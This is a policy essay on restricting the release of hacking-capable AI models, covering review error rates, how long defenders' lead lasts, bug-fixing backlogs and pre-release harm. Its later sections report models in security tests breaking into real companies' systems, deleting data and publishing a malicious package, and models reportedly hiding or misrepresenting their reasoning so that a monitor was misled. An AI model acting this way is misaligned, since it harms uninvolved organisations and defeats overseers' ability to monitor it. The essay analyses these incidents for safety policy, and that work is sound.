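Even a good review lets some dangerous models through. Suppose 20 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a review catches 80 per cent of those but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. It catches 16 dangerous models and misses 4. It also passes 72 of the 80 safe models, so 4 of the 76 models that pass, or about 5 per cent, are dangerous. In general, the share is:

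*d*(1 − *c*) / [*d*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)]

Here *d* is the share of models that are dangerous, *c* is the share of dangerous models that the review catches, and *f* is the share of safe models that it wrongly flags. Changing *c* alone makes a large difference.

| Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models that pass, out of 20 | Share of passing models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 12% |
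| 80% | 4 | 5% |
| 90% | 2 | 3% |
| 95% | 1 | 1% |

The review also flags eight safe models, a third of the models it flags. These mistakes are serious if flagged models stay off the market for months, but less so if developers release them with stronger safeguards, as OpenAI did with Astra.

The same review becomes less reassuring as AI improves and more new models are dangerous. Suppose half of them are, and the review catches 80 per cent of the dangerous models while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of the safe ones. Then 18 per cent of the models that pass would be dangerous. Adding a second, independent reviewer with the same error rates would raise the catch rate to 96 per cent and cut the dangerous share of passing models to about 5 per cent, but the two reviewers would together wrongly flag 19 per cent of the safe models. If both used the same tasks and token budgets, they would probably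 miss many of the same dangers. Britain's institute therefore has good reason to test models alongside American agencies, provided it designs its own tests.

Nobody knows the real error rates, because a danger that testing misses may never be discovered. Anthropic and OpenAI recognised the hacking ability of Mythos Preview and Astra before releasing them widely, which suggests that developers can usually spot a large advance in an ability they are looking for. It is less clear that testing will find biological dangers before release, or abilities that nobody has thought to test.

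### What thirty days can cover

OpenAI took 25 days to go from being unable to rule out Critical ability in Astra to concluding that the model had it. The American review framework allows testers 30 days. OpenAI knew the model well and already suspected what it would find, so a government team starting from nothing might need longer.

A month is long enough for standard benchmarks, repeated simulated attacks and several multi-day searches for flaws. It also allows a serious attempt to break the safeguards, since AISI often found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 within hours, and written biology exercises, which took Anthropic's participants only a few days. A laboratory trial that recruits and supervises more than a hundred novices would be very hard to complete in that time. Results must also be checked, and AISI warns that pressure to work quickly may prevent outside testers from checking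 for cheating as thoroughly as they should.

A short review is also likely to miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 sessions, testers who run 10,000 sessions have less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. A product with millions of users would produce the same behaviour many times in its first week.

Reviewers also cannot test versions and tools that do not exist yet. Mythos Preview's results improved between April and May while its name stayed the same, and AISI notes that later versions of the same model can be notably more capable. Customers may also give a model better software or a much larger token budget than the testers did. Developers could partly address these gaps by sending significant updates back for testing, and reviewers could publish the version, tools and token budget used for each result so that others know when it is out of date.

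## How long a head start lasts and what defenders do with it

The third and fourth premises of the argument for restricting release are that attackers lack an equivalent model while the restrictions last, and that defenders use that time to make their systems safer. These premises need to be tested together, because the length of the lead defenders need depends on how fast they work.

### When others caught up with Mythos Preview

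On 26 June 2026, 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with it on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Sol used about a third as many output tokens. Attackers could not use Sol's capabilities freely, because OpenAI first gave access to only about 20 partners and then launched the model with safeguards. When a rival lab catches up, defenders lose their head start only if the rival's safeguards are weak.

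Open-weight models are a more direct threat to the head start, since anyone who downloads one can strip out its safeguards. In July, American and British government testers jointly examined Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Kimi K3 failed to run code of its own choosing on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20. As NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains, ExploitBench gives the model a vulnerability and tests whether it can develop a complete exploit, so this result does not show how well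 Kimi K3 finds flaws.

Three weeks later, on 14 August, another Chinese company, Z.ai, announced a much stronger open-weight model called GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had let the model practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. The company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to strengthen safety controls, and gave selected security partners access first. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time.

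Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in describing Z.ai's model as dangerous. CAISI separately rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, which supports Anthropic's general account but does not show that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview.

On the public evidence, the third premise held for Mythos Preview's exploit-writing skill for a little under five months. In May, Anthropic's researchers expected the lead to last another six to twelve months, but Z.ai published its model's weights about three months later. A state agency with its own private model may have caught up sooner without outsiders knowing.

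### Why estimates of the lead differ

Several researchers have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag for general ability, and in October Barry made a similar comparison for cybersecurity alone in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by Britain's AISI, reports the institute's own hacking tests on GLM-5.2, Z.ai's previous model. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

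| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 on a cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |
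| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Estimates of the gap vary partly because researchers measure it at different times. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and the gap grew by a day each day for the next 29 days because no better open-weight model appeared. Measurements on release day therefore show the gap at its narrowest.

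The measured head start also depends on which skill is tested. GLM-5.2 kept up better on short tasks than on AISI's 32-step network attack, where it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or could not sustain a long plan. The institute also considers its simulated attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. GLM-5.3 did best at finding flaws, scoring 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities. Axios reports that this was higher than Fable 5's score.

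The gap is probably wider on private benchmarks because some developers have trained their models, deliberately or not, on material resembling the public benchmarks. A model used in an attack usually faces an unfamiliar target, so the private results may be a better guide to how it would perform. But AISI did not make the special effort that a determined attacker would make to get the best out of the open-weight models.

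The cybersecurity figures are more relevant to how long defenders have than Raschka's three months, and the latest evidence suggests about five months. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models performed about equally on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, and that neither completed the institute's hardest network. Anyone could therefore download a model of comparable skill 148 days after Mythos 5's launch.

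AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July. Attackers' tools can keep improving even when the gap is steady. Defenders then have about the same few months to prepare for each new advance, and they may still be dealing with the last one.

Most of these measurements start from models that the public could already use, so they understate the lead of the labs' best unreleased models. Raschka acknowledges that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. OpenAI, for example, took up to 122 days to match Mythos Preview, rather than 80, if the count starts from Anthropic's first internal use of the model. The hidden part of the lead grows when a company keeps a finished model to itself, as Anthropic began doing with its new models on 30 November. This extra lead helps a bank repair its systems only if the bank, or whoever writes its software, can use the model too.

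### Efficiency and distillation

A company that is behind can sometimes catch up without repeating all the leader's work. Z.ai said in its announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from a very large body of text. The two models were only about two months apart, so if Z.ai's account is right, a developer can add a great deal of hacking skill to an existing model in that time.

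Running an attack is also becoming cheaper. AISI calculated that a 100-million-token attempt at its network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the best models' performance within a year or less.

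Greater efficiency shortens the time before ordinary criminals can afford a given level of skill, such as Mythos Preview's. This matters more for a head start than the gap between the leading labs and their followers, which need not narrow because efficiency helps the leading labs too.

The effect of distillation is harder to establish. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, 佘 (2026) writes that Chinese developers released few notable models for about two months after American labs tightened their defences against distillation. Many people took this as indirect proof that the Chinese companies had depended on distillation. Moonshot then introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, which 佘 considers the clearest counterexample because the model improved while the defences were in place. Moonshot attributes the earlier Kimi K3's gains to its original architecture.

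Neither the lull nor the recovery is conclusive. Two months is a short time to detect a trend, and Chinese companies were still releasing small, fast models. Moonshot could also have used answers collected before the defences tightened, or found ways around them.

GLM-5.3 is a better test of how much restricting access can do. Anthropic had never put Mythos Preview on general sale, and Fable 5 blocked requests for exploits, so Z.ai had little opportunity to copy exploit-writing directly from either. GLM-5.3 still came close to matching Mythos Preview. Z.ai may have used other models' answers to improve GLM-5.3's general programming, and its statement about post-training does not rule this out, since distillation commonly happens at that stage. Restricting access may therefore slow a competitor, but a lab cannot rely on it to stop one.

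### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

During the head start, about fifty partner organisations searched their own software with Mythos Preview, and Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. On 22 May, Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large network for delivering websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not report how many of the 10,000 vulnerabilities its partners had fixed in total.

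The records for open-source software are more detailed. By the same date, Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security firms and Anthropic staff had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 90.6 per cent of these were real vulnerabilities and that 62.4 per cent deserved a high or critical rating.

Far fewer had reached the people who could fix them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the company's figures for 22 May. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examines the records again when the project was almost five months old.

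| Open-source vulnerabilities, all severities | 22 May 2026 | About the start of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by the model | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,500 |
| Fixed | 97 | 202 or 421 |

For September, Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 fixes, but its ledger, which lists vulnerabilities individually, showed only 202. Garrity could not reconcile the two figures.

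Anthropic had given three reasons for the low number of fixes in May. Maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period before a flaw becomes public, some had fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. By September the 90 days had passed for everything disclosed by 22 May. Even if all 421 fixes were for those 1,596 vulnerabilities, they covered only 26 per cent of them. Some of the rest may have been fixed without an announcement, but overload probably explains much of the shortfall.

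Nobody had yet checked most of the findings, so Garrity's calculation that less than 1 per cent of all findings had been fixed is too harsh. His comparison of severity ratings is more useful. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. The raw totals therefore exaggerate the danger, and maintainers cannot safely use Claude's ratings to decide what to repair first.

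Counts of flaws are also a poor measure of how much harm the project prevented. One of the repaired flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used on billions of devices. Mythos Preview built an exploit for it that would have let an attacker forge certificates and run a fake bank website that looked identical to the real one. Repairing that flaw may have prevented more harm than repairing hundreds of minor ones.

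### Why finding outruns fixing

A company can search more software for flaws by paying for more computing power, but most of the later steps need people. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. The maintainer then has to design and test a repair. Anthropic says a high- or critical-severity bug takes two weeks to patch on average. At that rate, a small project that received 20 such reports and dealt with them one at a time would need 40 weeks, longer than nearly every estimate of the head start.

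Open-source maintainers were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to send its findings more slowly. On 22 May, Anthropic still had 827 confirmed high- or critical-severity flaws to disclose. The drawback of waiting is that other researchers find the same flaws in the meantime. Garrity counted 18 cases in which a maintainer had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it.

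Companies that own their code can patch vulnerabilities much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used the generally available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own software rather than having to go through volunteers. For fixing known flaws, having paid staff in charge of the code seems to matter more than having the most capable model.

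The US government's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, is supposed to help with the backlog. Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days, until 2 July, to form it with industry and operators of critical infrastructure. Its tasks are to keep groups from repeating each other's scans, confirm vulnerabilities, prioritize repairs and coordinate the distribution of patches. A shared list could spare maintainers duplicate reports of the same bug.

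But taking part is voluntary, and the order sets aside no money for the maintainers who do the repairs. It does tell officials to look for federal grants that could go to developers of AI vulnerability detection, but these would speed up detection, which is already the fastest step. The order does not require the clearinghouse to publish its results, so outsiders may find it hard to judge how many repairs it has sped up.

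### How much defenders can fix in time

A simple calculation shows how the length of the lead and the speed of repair work together. Suppose defenders know about a fixed set of flaws and repair half of those remaining every 90 days. The share they have fixed after *t* days is:

1 − 2^(−*t*/90)

Defenders have fixed 46 per cent after 80 days, the time OpenAI took to match Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, and 78 per cent after 195 days, the middle of Barry's estimate for open-weight models.

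A fix protects only the people who have installed it. Suppose each fix takes another 30 days to reach users, and a fifth of computers never get updated.

| Share of flaws, averaged over all computers | After 80 days | After 195 days |
|---|---|---|
| The maintainer has written a fix | 46% | 78% |
| The fix has reached users | 32% | 72% |
| The fix is on the computer | 26% | 58% |

The delivery delay reduces the benefit of a short lead more than that of a long one. Computers that never get updated also limit protection, which in this example cannot rise above 80 per cent however long the lab waits.

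The assumed pace of repair is also optimistic for open-source software. If maintainers fix about a quarter of the disclosed flaws every 100 days, which is roughly the best reading of the Glasswing figures, they will have written fixes for 21 per cent after 80 days and 43 per cent after 195. Anthropic had also not yet disclosed most of the flaws its model had reported. Very short restricted stages do little under either assumption. Defenders who repair half their flaws every 90 days would fix about 10 per cent in the 13 days for which Google and OpenAI restricted some of their models, or in the two weeks for which Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights. Such stages may still be long enough for a lab to adjust its safeguards, or for a bank to fix its few most urgent problems.

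### When a fix reveals the flaw

Fixing a flaw can temporarily make it more dangerous. Open-source projects often publish a fix in their code before sending users the update, and anyone who reads the change can work out what was wrong. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether an attacker with modest resources could use this interval, known as the patch gap. They gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, and up to 48 hours to attack the current version of Firefox.

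The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Its exploits let a web page read files from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Setting up and testing the experiment brought the total to more than $100,000, but an attacker would pay most of that only once. The researchers triggered no safeguards or refusals.

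Reading the fixes was not enough to attack the most recent versions. Those attacks also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla repaired on 27 October after the team reported it. Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although the researchers spent about $100,000 on them too. The results show that a downloadable model can carry out a working attack on a widely used and carefully maintained program, but not that every published fix leads to one.

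In the example with a 30-day delivery delay, after 80 days 14 per cent of the flaws have fixes that are public but have not reached users. If delivery took a week instead, the figure would be 3 per cent. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, which still leaves time for an attack that takes 12 hours. Ament and colleagues suggest that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship them. This is harder for open-source projects, whose contributors normally work in public.

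Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. This is weak evidence that no such attacks took place, because victims often discover break-ins late and rarely know which tools the intruder used. It does count against the idea that disaster follows as soon as attackers have an equivalent model. Defenders may have somewhat longer than the measured lead.

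### Who gets the head start

The case for giving defenders access first holds even if a capability eventually spreads. In a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner used the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. She argued that society should use this time to prepare, since the capability will spread anyway. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), by Ee and colleagues, sets out three levels of differential access: promoting access to low-risk tools, managing access to riskier ones, and denying access to the most dangerous by default. Even at the strictest level, they want defenders to have priority.

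Glasswing follows this approach, and some of its benefits reach people outside it. A small clinic that uses Firefox is safer because of Mozilla's fixes, though it has never had access to Mythos Preview. The clinic has no security team, so it probably could not have done much with the model. It needs someone to install updates and replace old equipment.

The benefits are weaker for organisations that depend on unusual or custom-made software, since no large partner will search it for them. They are also weaker for many foreign governments and banks. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Anthropic later extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, which still leaves out most of the world. When OpenAI objected to government-run previews in June, it also named "global partners" among those who lose out. Executive Order 14409 promises help to small American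 organisations such as rural hospitals. That help can include covered frontier models "where appropriate", but many of these organisations would also need staff to use the models.

A more general objection is that withholding a model deprives defenders of it while attackers find substitutes. Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* on 26 June that open-weight models had made the debate about restricting Mythos irrelevant. He was writing about a warning in which the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks.

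Uren's argument against the restriction was about two months early for exploit-writing. In July, Kimi K3 could not complete any ExploitBench task at the highest level, so Anthropic's restriction still denied many attackers a capability they could not easily get elsewhere. His argument became much stronger after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August. Withholding Mythos Preview's level of skill from honest penetration testers then hindered their work while preventing much less misuse, although newer closed models still offered abilities that no open-weight model matched.

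The objection is less convincing for the work most defenders need to do. Anthropic's comparison after the Amazon incident showed that weaker public models can already find many flaws, and maintainers have more reports than they can handle. If Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to a thousand more organisations in April to search open-source code, the backlog would probably have grown. Those organisations would have gained more from help checking reports, writing fixes and installing them, and a lab can offer much of that without releasing its most dangerous model.

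## Harm that can arise before any release

The argument for restricting release also depends on a model doing no serious harm while only its developer and the testers are using it. A decision about release cannot ensure this, because staff use the finished model before launch to write the company's software, run experiments and help build the next model. This internal deployment can last for months, or indefinitely if the model is never launched.

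### Four dangers inside the lab

Thieves can copy a model's weights as soon as the weights exist. If they do so before launch, they have an ability that no customer can yet buy. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive as saying that the company decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had" before training its next generation of models. Anthropic therefore did not consider its protection of the weights good enough for the models it was about to train.

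Employees and contractors can also misuse a model deliberately. Testers often work with versions that lack the usual safeguards, so they don't need a jailbreak. A contractor for Anthropic belonged to the group that used Mythos Preview without permission in April, although the group apparently did no harm. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since given outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. These evaluators may notice problems that the company has missed, but they also increase the number of people who could misuse the models.

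The model may also take harmful actions that nobody wanted. Inside a lab it often works as an agent with access to real computers, and the lab may have switched off the safeguards it builds for customers.

Finally, a model can speed up the development of more dangerous successors, even if the lab never sells it. Amodei writes that AI companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter training data. He thinks a model may soon be able to build its successor without any human involvement, and that this would be dangerous. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement that employees of AI companies signed in July, warns that automated research could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it.

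### Tests that reached real systems

The best public evidence of harm before release comes from safety tests. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the models were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training.

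Two days after that disclosure, Anthropic began checking 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic found a fourth in August and disclosed it in September. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as severe.

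All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The instructions did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in customers' versions because the aim was to measure their full ability.

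| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
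| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed | Repeatedly concluded that it was in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The damage was limited, but it affected organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. Opus 4.7 gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data and deleted some records. Mythos 5's package was available for about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of the affected systems to enter a security company's database. When Anthropic contacted the affected organisations in July, the two it could reach had not noticed anything. The January incident with the early version of Opus 4.6 went undetected for about seven months.

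Other developers had similar problems. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reported that Meta had confirmed one case. Google confirmed another, in which Gemini entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

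### A mistake in the set-up or in the model

In July, Anthropic considered its first three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the main fault lay in the test set-up rather than the models' behaviour. It argued that the models had reasonably believed what Anthropic had told them. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models, the internal research model, stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

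Anthropic's September assessment is harsher. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It now thinks the models showed bias in dismissing evidence that the systems were real, and acted recklessly to finish their task.

Anthropic reached this view partly by restarting the models from points in the original records and changing the evidence they saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model usually continued its attack when Anthropic reran it, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 responded better, and was much less likely to proceed when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

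These experiments are good evidence that the false instruction was not the only cause, but they do not suggest that the models had hidden plans. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination with other agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise, though this made little difference to the organisations that the models broke into.

As of July, Anthropic had counted six harmful runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The rate may be this low because most of the runs never gave a model both an open connection and a reason to use it. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models seem to behave better, although they took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which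 was true this time.

Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and could not be solved within the permitted systems. It has since added one.

### Containing the tests

The conditions that make a test of hacking ability informative also make it dangerous. Testers remove the safeguards, instruct the model to attack something and give it hours to succeed. After the July disclosure, Willison (2026) called this kind of testing "a spectacularly risky business". Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, so in this respect the version on general sale was safer than the versions under test.

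Testers can take some simple precautions, such as checking every route to the internet before they start, watching the run as it happens, and telling the model which systems it may attack. The January incident suggests that they should also give the model a way to abandon the task. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards.

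Monitoring is harder because a model's explanation can mislead the monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run. These monitors caught the other incidents but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because its reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions during a run, caught this behaviour reliably. A lab therefore needs some controls that do not depend on the model's explanations, such as physical separation from the internet.

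Strict isolation makes a test less realistic, and a model may behave differently on an obviously artificial network than on the open internet. Testers may sometimes have good reasons to allow a connection, as Britain's institute did, but they need to be able to stop the model quickly. The same applies to government reviewers, so each additional reviewer adds another place where a test can go wrong.

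### Whether to keep the strongest models internal

On 24 November Axios published Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. The models had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced had reportedly hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

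Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models*, reports that staff were discussing whether the companies should keep future frontier models for internal use, offer outsiders only narrower products, or stop training more powerful models. Some employees thought the control problems were fixable.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility also covered training and its own use of models, and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denies that staff have these doubts. But the sources are anonymous and the article includes no test results, so outsiders cannot judge how close the models came to causing serious harm.

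There is a reasonable case for keeping such a model internal. A few thousand employees are easier to vet and monitor than millions of customers. Criminals cannot use the model without getting into the company's systems, competitors cannot distil it from its answers, and the lab can switch it off without cutting off hospitals or banks that depend on it.

The argument against this is partly about power, because an internal model gives one company an ability that nobody else has. In November, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. A proof can be published for everyone, but a lab could use similar ability to find software flaws or improve its next model and keep the benefit to itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects more broadly to trusting the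 head of a leading AI company with so much power, even if that person's concern about safety is sincere.

Internal use can also hide risks. Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its launch, but outsiders cannot find faults in a model they have never had access to. If a model damages only the lab's own systems, the public may never hear about the damage. Embedded evaluators reduce this problem if they can report what they find, but they do not spread the model's benefits or the power that comes with it.

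Restricting a model to internal use is a good precaution when the main risk is misuse by customers. It protects poorly against a model that deceives the people supervising it, because a lab is likely to use its strongest model to work on the systems that will train and monitor later models.

A lab has to test a model, and usually begins using it internally, whether it plans a restricted release or an immediate general one. Much of the early risk is therefore the same, and the incidents in testing do not by themselves show that immediate general release would be better. Restriction adds risk mainly when it lengthens the period in which a powerful model is used with little outside scrutiny.

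### What Anthropic changed in November

On 30 November, six days after the Axios report, Amodei described several voluntary measures that Anthropic had taken or would take to address different dangers.

Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing and running its models to alignment and related work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

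Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of its length. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The estimate is low because Anthropic's staff can keep running experiments and improving their methods with existing models, and a training run that starts in January can benefit from what they learn. Lifland thinks the figure is slightly too low.

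Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate if the delay pushes back the next product but the company later recovers most of the lost time. The delay is therefore a weak way to slow AI down, but it could make the next model harder to steal and better behaved. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether it will. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just reached a natural gap between training runs. In September, after earlier temporary slowdowns, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that companies needed to use the extra time for serious preventative controls, "which still seem to be missing".

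In the passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei explains that Anthropic paused general release because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. The pause therefore addresses misuse by customers, not theft or unsafe actions inside the company. Amodei also says Anthropic had delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. That delay is the measure most directly relevant to harm before release, but he did not name the model or say how long the delay lasted.

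After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. The wait is meant to slow the use of AI to build better AI. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the company considers this an experiment. As worded, the promise allows Anthropic to use the model for other work from the first day, including safety research and ordinary programming. Amodei proposes legally requiring all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days.

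In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such waiting periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Lifland gives estimates for two earlier milestones.

| Wait after each new model | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
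| 14 days | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 to 90 days | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90 days | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

A 14-day wait can cause a total delay of more than 14 days because it applies to each new model. But the total delay is less than the sum of the waits, since researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. Lifland also stresses that his figures are medians of very wide ranges.

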